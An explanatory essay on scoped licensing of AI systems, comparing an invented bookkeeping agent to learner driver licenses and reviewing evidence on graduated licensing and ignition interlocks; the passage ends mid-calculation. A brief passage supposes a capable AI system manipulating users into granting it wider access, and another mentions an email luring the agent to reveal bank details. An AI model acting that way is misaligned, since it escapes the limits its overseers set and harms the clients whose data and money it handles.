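# Licensing AI systems for limited uses: what restricted licenses teach

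## What does it mean to license an AI system for limited use?

A government with doubts about an AI system can refuse it, approve it, or let it operate within limits. The third option, scoped authorization, covers only stated tasks, tools, users, places or conditions. People have worked under such permissions for far longer than software has, usually through a restricted license, which allows an activity only under listed conditions. Most readers will have held one as learner drivers.

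The middle column of the table lists the parts of a learner license in New South Wales, Australia, from the NSW Government's *Learner driver licence*. The right-hand column fills in the same parts for an invented AI agent that an accounting firm runs to keep the books of a small furniture wholesaler. An agent is a system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as browsers, files or payment systems.

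| Part | Learner driver | Invented bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | One person, aged 16 or over, who has passed eyesight and knowledge tests | The accounting firm, for one version of the agent |
| What it allows | Driving a car | Reading invoices and bank records, drafting ledger entries, preparing payments |
| Conditions | At most 90 km/h; L plates; no towing, phone or alcohol | One client's accounts; suppliers already on file; at most $500 a payment and $2,000 a day; no tax filings |
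| Supervisor | A fully licensed driver in the next seat | A bookkeeper, who approves each payment before it goes out and checks the ledger daily |
| What lifts the limits | For under-25s, ten months and 120 logged hours (20 at night), then tests | 2,000 entries that the bookkeeper has checked, 200 of them from month-end, then an outside test |
| Expiry | Five years; renewal requires a new knowledge test | Twelve months, or the day the supplier changes the underlying model |
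| Cost of a breach | Penalties for the offence; suspension or disqualification at 4 demerit points in three years | Immediate loss of payment access; the firm makes good the client's loss |

The supervisor's position matters because they may need to intervene. Under section 12509 of the California Vehicle Code, the accompanying driver must sit where they can help control the car and avoid a collision. Permit holders may not drive alone even to their driving test, according to the California DMV's *Instruction Permit Requirements*. Someone who reads a report the next morning does not supervise in this sense. So the bookkeeper approves payments before the money moves, while ledger entries can wait for the daily check because they are easy to reverse.

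Proposals for real agents contain much the same list. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy agents, describes an "Agent Operating Envelope" of permitted and prohibited actions, required approvals, accounts, data, tools and counterparties. The envelope also has a duration and conditions for revocation. The organization has to judge it as a whole, including sequences of actions and the total amount of risky activity. This is why the table includes a daily cap. With the $500 limit alone, the agent could prepare forty payments of $499 in an afternoon without breaking a rule, and a busy bookkeeper might approve them all.

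Some parts of the learner's license fit software badly. The person who passes a driving test is the one who later drives, but a supplier can replace the model inside an agent overnight and keep the product's name. The invented license therefore applies to a specific version and lapses when the model changes. Demerit points are also a poor fit because they rely on the driver wanting to keep driving, so the penalty for an agent has to fall on the firm.

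Expiry and revocation also raise legal questions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a 2025 analysis of US law, concludes that procedural due process would require the government to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. If a license stated an end date and the grounds for withdrawal, the holder would at least know what it had been promised.

### Approval, bans, terms of use and training licenses

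*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) describes licensing as a system in which an activity is unlawful until the applicant has shown that it should be lawful. A limited license permits only the uses it names. If a firm is licensed to use an AI agent for bookkeeping and the license does not mention payroll, the agent may not run payroll. Outright approval would let the firm try using it for payroll, and a ban would stop the firm from using it at all.

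Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may carry out part or all of its plans. A decision to allow only part of them, such as letting an AI system do bookkeeping but not make payments, is a scoped authorization.

A supplier's terms of use may set the same limits as a public license, but a contract is what makes them binding. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal by Verma, Salha and colleagues for a US agency for AI, describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, barred the Pentagon from using its systems for mass surveillance of citizens or in fully autonomous weapons. Tension followed, and some agencies turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI. A customer who dislikes one company's terms can look for another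 company, but a public license would put the same limit on every supplier in the field.

A license to train a model governs whether a developer may build it, but not whether the model may then be used for a particular job, such as keeping a wholesaler's books. ControlAI, an advocacy group, would require a license for training that uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Training licenses address hazards that arise before a license for use would apply. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) gives the example of a rival country stealing a powerful model from a poorly secured computing cluster before the developer has released it.

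### Model, product, deployer or user

In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would hold one to develop a model in them and another to offer the finished model to customers. An AI bookkeeping agent involves more parties. A software company builds the agent on someone else's model and connects it to ledgers and banks, an accounting firm deploys it, and a bookkeeper uses it. "Developer" usually means the party that builds the AI system, and "deployer" means the one that puts it to use with customers, patients or the public. A license could attach to the model, the product built on it, the deployer or the individual user.

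What the license covers determines what an assessor can test. A license on the model would cover every product that contains it, which saves work, but the model's developer cannot know which bank accounts an agent will reach. The payment cap and the supplier list are part of the product, so an assessor can try to break them there. Whether a bookkeeper checks each payment depends on the accounting firm, so testing at the software company cannot show it. A license on the user would show that the bookkeeper had some training, but the agent would go unexamined.

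It also determines who has to return for a new license. Carpenter and Ezell note that companies all along the distribution chain modify AI systems, by further training or by embedding them in other software, which can change the risk. Deployers control the conditions in which a system is used and may add their own monitoring and safeguards, which is a reason to license them. But they often have less expertise and money than developers, and less access to proprietary information about the system.

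*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would avoid choosing a single level by authorizing each deployment, meaning one system in one context, after scoring it for risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability. This suits limited licenses because most of the conditions in the table concern the agent and the firm together. However, the regulator could have to make many more decisions. If a thousand accounting firms used the same agent, each might have to apply separately unless the regulator approved standard arrangements in bulk.

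### Novices, offenders and limited professions

Restricted licenses serve three purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to let beginners gain experience while the law reduces the danger. According to the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, applicants under 18 must complete 50 hours of supervised practice before getting a provisional license. For the first 12 months with that license, they may not drive between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., and they may not carry passengers under 20 without a parent, guardian or other licensed driver aged 25 or older. A graduated license is one whose limits are lifted in stages as the holder gains experience or passes checks.

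Some restricted licenses are a response to misconduct. A court might let a drunk driver back on the road only in a car that tests the driver's breath before it starts. This is meant to prevent more drunk driving while still letting the person get to work. Britain uses a less targeted measure for new drivers, who lose their license and return to learner status if they collect six or more penalty points within two years, according to Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Keep Learning & The Law*.

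In the professions, the limit can last for a whole career. A licensed professional's scope of practice defines which acts they may lawfully perform, for which patients, and with how much supervision. Dental hygienists, for example, clean teeth but leave extractions to dentists, and they aren't regarded as dentists in training. This arrangement lets people do the routine work their training covers and reserves the rest for those with longer training.

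An AI license could borrow from any of these, and the choice affects what should happen after a good year. A regulator should offer the bookkeeping agent a route to wider powers if it treats the agent as a novice, but need not if it treats the agent as a hygienist, because 2,000 correct ledger entries are weak evidence about tax advice. If the agent has paid a fraudulent invoice and the regulator lets it resume work, the new conditions should concern payments. A product that a company designed and tested for one job looks more like the hygienist than the learner driver, although the learner driver is the more popular comparison.

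### Intended use

California's rules for young drivers have exceptions for medical need, school, work and family. To use one, the driver must carry a signed note from a physician, school official, employer or parent. A police officer at the roadside can check the time but can't see the purpose of the trip.

Licenses for products depend heavily on purpose. A product's intended use is the use its maker stated and for which it was assessed and authorized. Assessors rely on it to decide what to test. Out-of-scope use is any use, by a person or by the system itself, that the authorization does not cover. Some limits can be enforced without knowing the purpose of an action. For example, a payment system with a $500 limit can reject a $501 payment without knowing what it is for. Other limits depend on purpose. Verma and colleagues sort AI systems into three tiers by the harm they could do, and place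 note-taking tools in the lowest tier provided that nobody uses them for medical purposes. A tool therefore leaves that tier when a doctor starts using it for medical dictation, even if its code is unchanged.

### Licensing proposals since 2016

Limited licenses for AI were proposed before chatbots brought the idea to Congress. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) proposed a US agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Certification would be voluntary. If a certified system did harm, the victim would have to prove negligence. If an uncertified system did harm, everyone from its designer to its operator would face strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, and the victim could recover the full sum from any of them. The agency could certify a system only for certain settings, or only for use with certain safety procedures. Scherer also wanted a fast track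 for moving a certified system into a new setting. His example was a move from autonomous road vehicles to autonomous airplanes, which now seems a rather large change for a fast track.

After an accident, a court would hold a hearing to determine whether the system still matched a certified version and, if not, when it had stopped matching. Only those responsible before that point would keep their protection. This works for a product that leaves its scope when someone alters it, but not for the note-taking tool, which the doctor has not altered.

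*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed requiring certain classes of new algorithms to get approval from an agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration before anyone could sell or distribute them. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included licenses for advanced models. Two advocacy groups backed a similar scheme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, and asked that it cover high-risk uses of narrow AI as well as general-purpose systems.

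Altman proposed basing licensing on how capable a model is, and much of the debate that followed was about who may build one. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argued that training costs fall too quickly for any such rule to last. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and Falcon, then among the most capable open language models, cost an estimated less than $1 million. The paper argued that a licensing rule would work for a few years at most and would hand the market to a few large companies in the meantime. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission drew on his experience with more than three million radio licenses, which he said had come to protect the businesses that held them and had not stopped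 pirate stations from broadcasting. He expected freely available models to make "pirate AI" just as easy.

These objections are weaker against a license for use. An accounting firm has an address, clients and a reputation, and it would struggle to hide the software it uses to run its business. The objections still have some force, since a firm could download an open model and use it on the ledgers without telling anyone. Limited licenses also would not necessarily be easier on small companies, if each new use meant another round of testing and fees.

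Later proposals dealt more directly with how AI is used. One, for an "AI driver's licence", would require users of advanced systems to complete a course and an exam, taking roughly five to twelve hours in total, and require deployers to check that their customers had passed. A single license would give its holder access to every advanced system, so it would restrict who uses AI but barely limit what they use it for. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes an application license, alongside its training license and a separate license for large data centers. Developers would declare the purposes and sectors for which they intend to use a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the application was substantially similar to an existing one and the model had gained no significant capabilities, though sector-specific approvals would still apply.

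### What the license does not name

ControlAI says the application license is meant to prevent a company that builds a dangerous general-purpose model from seeking approval for one narrow use in one sector and so avoiding scrutiny of everything else the model can do. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and its uses are not fixed when it is built. The model inside the bookkeeping agent can also draft contracts, interpret blood tests and look for security flaws in code, and the license does not remove any of these abilities.

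People, like general-purpose AI systems, can do things their licenses don't allow. A dental hygienist could forge a prescription, for example. To limit such abuse, the law relies largely on the hygienist's wish to keep a career and on the small number of patients one person can see in a day. Neither restraint applies to software that runs in thousands of offices at once.

Control of access can carry over from restricted licenses to AI systems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates the technical access a system has from the actions it has permission to take. For example, a system may be able to read posts on a social media site but lack permission to publish any. The paper advises granting only what the task requires. It also warns that a highly capable system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more, so the people responsible for enforcing the limits could be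 persuaded to loosen them.

Testing runs into the same difficulty. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulators usually know where to look for harm, such as in the liver, and have established ways to measure it. Nobody has a comparable list for general-purpose models. An assessor can count the agent's mistakes on 2,000 invoices, but that count is little help in predicting what the agent will do when a supplier's email asks it for the client's bank details. An assessor who tests only the uses named on the license may never send that email.

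## Do graduated licenses make new drivers safer?

New Zealand introduced graduated driver licensing in 1987, and by 2012 every US state had some version of it. The rules differ between places and took effect at different times, so researchers can compare the crash records of teenagers who had to follow them with those of teenagers who did not. This makes driving a good way to test whether restricted licenses work as intended.

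In *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) count a program as graduated only if it has three stages. In the learner stage, a new driver may drive only with a supervisor. In the intermediate stage, the driver may drive alone, but under conditions that lower the risk, such as a night curfew, a cap on passengers or a stricter alcohol limit. The final stage is a full license, which lifts those conditions. California's provisional license, with its 11 p.m. curfew, is an intermediate stage.

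Graduated licenses exist because teenagers need practice and their practice is dangerous. Mile for mile, teenage drivers in the US and Canada crash three to ten times as often as older, more experienced ones. *The potential impact of Graduated Driver Licensing in Northern Ireland* (Kinnear, Hammond and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways a program might help: it gives novices more supervised practice, keeps them out of the riskiest conditions while they gain experience, and delays the full license until they are more mature. Extra practice should make people better drivers, whereas a curfew prevents late-night crashes even if the driver learns nothing.

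### What happened to crash rates

Russell and colleagues reviewed 34 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. The studies covered 21 programs, most of them American, as well as analyses of more than 40 US states together. Crash rates fell in every jurisdiction. Among 16-year-olds, the median fall was 15.5%, with a range of 8% to 27%. The review's abstract gives 15.5% as the median for a program's first year, but its results section gives 11% for the first year and 15.5% for later ones. For teenagers as a whole, the median falls were smaller, at 5.5% in the first year and 9.5% afterwards.

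These figures allow for changes that affected everyone. In one program, crashes among 16-year-olds fell 34%, from 387 to 256 per 10,000 people. Over the same period, the rate for people aged 25 and over, whom the reviewers used as a comparison, fell 13%, from 238 to 207. Subtracting the 13% from the 34% gives the program an estimated effect of 21%.

The underlying studies are fairly weak. All of them compare whole populations, usually before and after a law, and few record how strictly the police enforced it. Five had no comparison group, and sixteen did not use statistics to separate the law's effect from other influences. Teenagers also tend to rush to get a license just before new rules start, which leaves fewer new drivers in the following months and makes the law look more effective in short studies. Russell and colleagues thought the studies too different to pool, so the 15.5% is a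 middle value from five of them, not a precise estimate. The evidence that there was a fall is stronger than the evidence for its size, since most of the seventeen studies with stronger statistical methods also found one.

*Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011) reports separate effects for two limits. It is a US National Institutes of Health summary of an analysis by James Fell, Michael Todd and Robert Voas, which the agency funded. Laws against night driving cut fatal night crashes among 16- and 17-year-old drivers by an estimated 10%, compared with states that had no such law. Limits on teenage passengers cut fatal crashes with teenagers on board by 9%. Each percentage applies only to the crashes that the rule targets. If a fifth of these drivers' fatal crashes happened at night, a 10% cut in those would lower the total by 2%.

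Queensland, in Australia, tightened several rules at once on 1 July 2007. Novices under 25 now had to hold a learner license for twelve months instead of six and log 100 hours of supervised driving. In their first year of driving alone, they could carry only one passenger under 21 between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., family excepted, and could not use a phone even hands-free. Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues (2018), in *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*, evaluated the reform with an interrupted time series. The method fits a line to the monthly crash rate before the reform, then tests whether the line jumps on the starting date and whether its slope changes afterwards:

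log *y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*G*ₜ + β₃(*t* × *G*ₜ) + *e*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the crash rate in month *t*, and *G*ₜ is 0 before the reform and 1 after it. β₁ is the slope before the reform, β₂ is the jump at the reform, and β₃ is the change in slope. The error term *e*ₜ can be correlated from month to month, because crashes in one month tend to resemble those in the month before.

Injury crashes per 10,000 novice licenses were roughly level before the reform, then fell by 13.1% a year. But other drivers also improved over this period. Novices' share of all injury crashes fell by only 3.0% a year, and their share of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone did not measurably change. Newly licensed drivers improved by 9.3% a year, compared with 6.7% for fully licensed drivers aged 25 to 29.

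A global economic downturn had begun at about the same time, and young people without jobs may have driven less. Crashes involving alcohol fell by 18.6% a year, faster than any other kind that Senserrick and colleagues examined, although the alcohol limit for young novices had not changed. The researchers suggest that this drop may have been a side effect of the night passenger rule. It could also have happened because young people had less money to spend on drinking. Because Queensland changed so many rules together, the time series cannot show which of them mattered.

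### Why estimates run from 5% to 40%

According to Kinnear and colleagues, reported falls in young drivers' crashes range from 5% to 40%. Much of the spread comes from differences in the rules. Northern Ireland had proposed to stop new drivers under 24 from carrying passengers aged 14 to 20 between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. for six months. Kinnear and colleagues predicted that this would prevent 30 casualties a year, and that two separate rules, one against carrying young passengers at any hour and one against driving at night with or without passengers, would prevent 241. Both versions would count as graduated licensing with night and passenger limits.

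McCartt, Teoh and colleagues (2010), in *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, found a similar gradient among real laws. The fatal-crash rate among 15- to 17-year-olds was 30% lower in states with laws rated good than in states with laws rated poor. A place that already licenses people late, after a hard test, has fewer crashes left for graduated licensing to prevent.

Researchers also count different things. Some study 16-year-olds, while others study all teenagers, most of whom no longer face the restrictions. Some count every reported crash and others only fatal ones. Kinnear and colleagues cite one set of estimates in which graduated licensing reduced crashes overall by 19%, injury crashes by 6% and fatal crashes by 26%. Some researchers divide the number of crashes by the number of teenagers, others by the number of licensed drivers and a few by the miles driven.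 That choice determines whether we can learn anything about driving skill from their results.

### Fewer crashes without better driving

Crashes per teenager are the product of three numbers:

crashes per teenager = drivers per teenager × miles per driver × crashes per mile

Drivers per teenager and miles per driver together determine exposure, the amount of risky activity people undertake. Greater skill changes only the crashes per mile. The table applies the formula to an invented town with 1,000 sixteen-year-olds.

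| | Before the law | Less driving | Less driving, and little at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Miles per driver per year | 4,000 | 3,750 | 3,750 |
| Crashes per million miles | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Crashes per 1,000 teenagers | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| Crashes per 100 drivers | 8 | 7.5 | 6 |

In the middle column, a longer learner stage delays some licenses and some trips, but nobody drives any better. A researcher could correctly report that crashes fell by 25% per teenager, by about 6% per licensed driver, or not at all per mile driven.

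The last column adds a curfew. Suppose these teenagers have 15 crashes per million miles by day and 65 by night, and the curfew cuts night driving from 10% of their miles to 2%. Their average drops from 20 crashes per million miles to 16, although they drive exactly as well as before. So a fall in crashes per mile doesn't prove learning either, because the remaining miles may just be easier.

Real data show the same pattern. Four of the studies in the Cochrane review reported rates both per head of population and per licensed driver, and the falls per licensed driver were consistently smaller. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2015), in *The association of graduated driver licensing with miles driven*, estimated miles driven as well. They combined national travel surveys from three periods between 1995 and 2009 with records of fatal crashes, and compared teenagers under graduated licensing laws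 with teenagers not under them. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Age | Fatal crashes per person | Miles driven | Fatal crashes per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −37% (−53 to −9) | −21% (−37 to −2) | −17% (−35 to +6) |
| 17 | −17% (−40 to +17) | −20% (−37 to +3) | +3% (−20 to +35) |
| 18 | −7% (−28 to +19) | −8% (−23 to +9) | +1% (−16 to +23) |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that, if the laws caused these differences, about half of the improvement at age 16 came from less driving and half from fewer crashes per mile. Any effect of learning would have to be part of the drop in crashes per mile, but the interval for that drop includes zero, and a curfew could account for some of it. At 17, the best estimate is that all of the improvement came from less driving.

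Teenagers do not seem to have replaced driving with something more dangerous, such as cycling along the same roads, which would have offset part of the safety gain. A companion paper, *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents* (2016), used one-day travel diaries from about 12,400 teenagers aged 16 and 17. Sixteen-year-olds under the laws made 16% fewer trips as drivers, while their total trips barely changed. The diaries showed no clear move to walking or cycling, though the estimates for any one kind of transport are rough. Kinnear and colleagues cite a separate analysis of US deaths from 1995 to 2012, which found no rise in deaths among 16-year-old passengers, pedestrians or cyclists, and 11% fewer traffic deaths at that age overall.

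A study of Michigan found that injury crashes among teenage drivers fell by 34% after the state adopted graduated licensing. The fall was larger in areas with more places selling alcohol and, after dark, in areas with cinema complexes. Curfews are meant to stop trips to such places. Reduced exposure to risk is the best-supported explanation for the success of these programs. This means the benefit lasts only as long as the limits do, unless novices learn to drive more safely in the meantime.

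### Whether novices learn more

*National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* (Masten, 2011) examined fatal crashes in all US states from 1986 to 2007, looking at each part of graduated licensing programs while holding the others constant. Longer learner periods, passenger limits and an 11 p.m. curfew were all associated with fewer fatal crashes among 16- to 19-year-olds taken together, but required hours of supervised practice were not. States that set no minimum number of hours had the best result for that component. McCartt and colleagues also found no independent link between required hours and fatal crashes.

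Practice may still help, since learners may not drive all the hours required, and an hour on the same empty road teaches less than an hour in the rain. But these results weaken the case for any license that lifts its limits after a set amount of supervised work, as the invented bookkeeping agent's does after 2,000 checked entries. With software, it is also unclear whether the system learns anything from that period. In Masten's data, permits that teenagers had to hold for nine to twelve months went with 26% fewer fatal crashes at 16, but this is weaker support for practice than it looks, because a longer permit also keeps them from driving alone for longer.

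Better evidence on learning would come from following individual drivers after they start to drive alone. *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) followed about 1.1 million novices in North Carolina and a sample of 517,000 in California over their first three years without a supervisor. In North Carolina, 43.2% of those who got their license at 16 under the old system had a crash within three years, against 39.7% under graduated licensing. Kinnear and colleagues cite this study as evidence of a longer-term benefit. But the crash rate also fell among novices aged 25 to 54, whom the new rules did not cover, from 22.4% to 20.5%. The rates fell by about 8% in both groups, so these totals show little sign of a lasting effect from the program.

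Results from California give more support to the idea that graduated licenses make new drivers safer. Crashes that killed or injured someone became 9% less frequent among drivers licensed at 16, even though they became 8% more frequent among novices aged 25 to 54. But Foss and colleagues found that the benefit for those who started younger lasted only a year or two, by which time people who had started at 18 were improving faster. The limits on night driving and passengers cover part of that period, so it is difficult to tell whether young drivers crashed less because they had learned to drive better or because the limits kept them out of riskier situations.

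The clearest sign that novices learn comes from the road test. In Ohio, applicants under 18 must complete 24 hours of instruction in class or online, eight hours of driving with a professional and 50 hours of practice, and must hold a permit for at least six months. None of these requirements apply from age 18. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, examined the records of 136,643 people under 25 who first took the road test in 2018. About 22% of 16-year-olds failed at the first attempt, compared with 37% of 18-year-olds. Curfews can't explain that difference, because novices take the test before they drive alone. Money might explain some of it, since 39% of applicants from the poorest tenth of neighborhoods failed, compared with 25% from the richest tenth, and families who can pay for lessons may send their children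 for a license earlier. Training probably does teach novices to handle a car, but it is uncertain how much it reduces their crashes once the limits end.

### Older teenagers

Limits that keep 16-year-olds off the road might only postpone their crashes. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) examined this possibility in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, using quarterly figures from every US state between 1986 and 2007. Graduated licensing was associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds and 12% more among 18-year-olds, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*.

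Masten's dissertation uses the same kind of data to add up the gains and losses. Over twelve years, the three-stage programs kept a net 470 drivers aged 16 to 19 out of fatal crashes. On these figures, the later harm offset some of the earlier benefit, but most states were still better off. Masten thought any remaining bias in his method would probably exaggerate the decreases, because fatal crashes were becoming rarer anyway. This makes the increase at age 18 harder to dismiss as an artifact of the method.

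Such a rise could plausibly come about in two ways. Teenagers who follow the rules may reach 18 with less experience of driving alone, at night or with friends in the car. Others may avoid the rules by waiting until they turn 18, and then start with almost no practice. Survey evidence offers little support for the second explanation. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* (Tefft, Williams and Grabowski, 2014) found that only slightly more than half of young Americans had a license before they turned 18, but that those who had waited rarely gave graduated licensing as a reason.

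Later research has mostly failed to find the rise. Foss and colleagues, two of whom had written the 2011 paper, list four studies from 2013 and 2014 that generally found neither more crashes among 18-year-olds nor a notable increase in the number getting a license at that age. Zhu and colleagues similarly estimated in 2015 that fatal crashes per person at 18 were slightly lower under the laws, but their interval runs from 28% lower to 19% higher, so it doesn't rule out a 12% rise.

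Ohio records show that people who began driving at 18, without the graduated licensing program, had 180 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first year, the highest rate of any age group under 25. Those who began at 16 had 130. After adjusting for neighborhood income and education, time with a permit and test performance, Walshe and colleagues still found that the 16-year-olds' rate was 19% lower. In California before graduated licensing, by contrast, the youngest starters crashed the most.

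But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the 16-year-olds spent much of that year under restrictions, while 18-year-olds could drive at midnight with a car full of friends. The researchers also had no mileage data. The gap was widest in the first two months and had faded by the second half of the year. People who started between 21 and 24, who were also exempt, crashed about as rarely as the 16-year-olds.

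An obvious response is to apply the rules to every novice. As of 2014, New Jersey was the only US state that put new drivers of 18 and over through the full process, although Connecticut, Maryland and Maine had some requirements for them. Most of Canada, Australia and New Zealand cover novices up to 25 or of any age. In New Jersey, nobody can get a license to drive alone before 17, and Kinnear and colleagues cite falls there of 14% in all crashes and 25% in fatal crashes among 17-year-olds. That suggests the approach can work beyond 16, but it is weak evidence about beginners of 20. Foss and colleagues were doubtful about extending the American rules because they had done so little for 17-year-olds in California and North Carolina.

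Some risk may well move to later ages, but the evidence is mixed, and even the least favorable national estimate shows fewer teenagers in fatal crashes overall. Extending the program to older novices would stop people from avoiding it by waiting, but once the limits ended, younger drivers would still need to get the night-driving experience they had missed under the curfew.

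## What do restricted licenses do for offenders and professionals?

A restricted license after a drunk-driving conviction has less to do with practice than a novice's license does, because drunk drivers usually know how to drive. Its main tool is the ignition interlock, a breath tester wired to the car's ignition. Blueprints' *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction*, an entry in a registry of tested prevention programs, describes how it works. The engine will not start if the driver's breath is above a set point, usually 0.02 grams of alcohol per deciliter, a quarter of the legal limit in most US states. After the car starts, the driver must blow again about every 10 to 15 minutes, so having a sober friend start it is less useful. The device also logs each test.

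Early inventors tried to measure fitness to drive more directly. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reports that some prototypes tested the driver's reaction time, but people's reactions vary so much that the devices raised many false alarms. Breath alcohol is a weaker indicator of how well someone will drive, but a machine can measure it reliably.

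### Repeat offending with the device fitted

The clearest evidence comes from a randomized trial in Maryland of 1,387 drivers with several alcohol offenses each, whom the state had approved to drive again. Researchers assigned 698 of them to an ignition interlock for one year. The other 689 got a probationary license after agreeing not to drive with any alcohol in their blood, and reported to a probation monitor. During the year, about 17 people in the interlock group (2.4%) committed alcohol-related traffic violations, compared with about 46 (6.7%) in the other group, according to police records.

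Those figures include everyone assigned to an interlock, whether or not they had one. About 14% never met the requirements and stayed suspended, and 23% signed a statement that they owned no vehicle and would not drive without the device. So the trial measures the effect of the whole license condition rather than the interlock alone, and some of the benefit may have come from people who hardly drove.

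Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies, including this one. Nine compared drivers who had interlocks with drivers who did not, most of whom had suspended licenses. In those nine, the median re-arrest rate with the device was a quarter of the rate without it. Many of the drivers with interlocks had chosen them in exchange for a shorter suspension. They tended to be older and better paid, so the comparison might overstate the device's effect, although they also drove more and some groups had worse records. The Maryland trial avoids this problem, so its estimate of a 64% reduction is more reliable.

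*Do alcohol control policies work?*, a review of earlier reviews, rated the work of Elder and colleagues at high risk of bias and called interlocks only "possibly beneficial". That wording seems too cautious for the period when the device is in the car. A second Maryland trial, with 1,927 drivers and a two-year requirement, also found a benefit, though a smaller one, with a 36% lower rate of new alcohol offenses in the interlock group.

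### After removal

In most studies, the benefit ends when the interlock is removed. In the studies Elder and colleagues reviewed, the median re-arrest rate after removal was 93% of the comparison group's. Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences*, which summarizes a 2004 review, also reports no evidence of a lasting effect.

One reason may be that drivers adapt to the device without drinking less. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* describes a study that tested the blood, hair and urine of 300 Canadian offenders when they entered and left an interlock program. Drivers generally have fewer failed starts the longer they have the device, but these drivers' total alcohol consumption had not changed. They had apparently learned to drink when they did not need the car.

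The second Maryland trial is the main exception. In the two years after the requirement ended, the interlock group's rate of new offenses was still 32% lower. Two years with an interlock may be long enough to form a habit when one year is not. But 22% of the group had neither installed a device nor obtained a waiver. If they remained suspended, they may have driven less, which could explain some of the later difference.

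Many states now make removal of an interlock depend on the driver's record. In Washington State, a driver must complete the last 180 days without a violation, and a failed test restarts the count. GHSA's *Impact of Compliance-Based Removal Laws on Alcohol-Impaired Driving Recidivism* (2023), from the association of state highway safety offices, compared two states that had such laws with two that did not. In Tennessee and Washington, which had them, 1.7% and 3.7% of offenders offended again after getting an interlock, compared with 5.6% in Arkansas and 6.0% in Iowa. An interlock company funded the work, and the researchers picked states that could supply usable data. With only four states, whose police forces and courts differ, it is impossible to tell whether the removal rule caused the gap.

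A rule like this also has a loophole. Elder and colleagues point out that a driver could park the car for the last few months and produce a perfect record. They suggest requiring odometer readings or a minimum number of breath tests. A similar precaution would make sense for an AI agent whose limits end after a year without errors, since it may have done very little that year.

### Who installs one

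Interlocks only restrain drivers who install them, and many offenders don't. *Ignition Interlock Devices for all DUI Offenders* (2025) estimates that 15% of Americans arrested for drunk driving and 42% of those convicted install one. *Ignition Interlock Device Compliance and Monitoring* (2026), a report by Washington's legislative auditor, JLARC, found that 41% of the 65,782 drivers whom the state had required to use an interlock since 2018 had done so. The share was 30% among the lowest earners and 74% among the highest. A device costs about $2,700 a year, and half of the drivers required to use one earned less than $28,000.

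The other 59% may legally give up driving instead of installing a device, and nobody knows how many have. State police contacted 2,039 people in one county who had not installed a device, and 89% of those who responded said they were not driving, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Despite state law, most people ordered to use ignition interlock device*. That share may be too high, because people who were driving had an obvious reason to deny it to the police.

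Others avoid the requirement in court. After Washington extended the interlock requirement to first offenders, prosecutors reduced more drunk-driving charges to lesser offenses that did not carry it, according to *State laws mandating interlocks for all DUI offenders save lives* (IIHS, 2018). Even so, the repeat offense rate among first offenders was 5.6%, compared with an expected 7.7%, although only 38% of them installed a device. IIHS, which insurers fund, estimated that the rate could fall to 2% if all of them did. That assumes people who now avoid interlocks would behave like those who accept them, which is doubtful.

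Whether offenders accept an ignition interlock depends partly on the alternative. Elder and colleagues cite a program that let offenders choose between an interlock and electronically monitored home arrest, and about two-thirds chose the interlock. When the alternative is license suspension, many prefer the suspension.

### Fatal crashes

*State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021) compared US states from 2001 to 2019. For each state and quarter, it counted impaired drivers (those over the 0.08 limit) in fatal crashes. To control for traffic, road conditions and safer cars, it used drivers in fatal crashes that involved no impaired driver. Interlock laws covering every convicted drunk driver were associated with 26% fewer impaired drivers in fatal crashes than no interlock law. Laws covering repeat offenders and those with very high readings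 were associated with 20% fewer, and laws covering only repeat offenders with 9% fewer.

The 26% is hard to explain by the devices themselves. At most 40% of drinking drivers who die in crashes have an earlier drunk-driving offense, by the estimates that Elder and colleagues cite. Suppose that 42% of those people had an interlock at the time and that it would have prevented three-quarters of their crashes:

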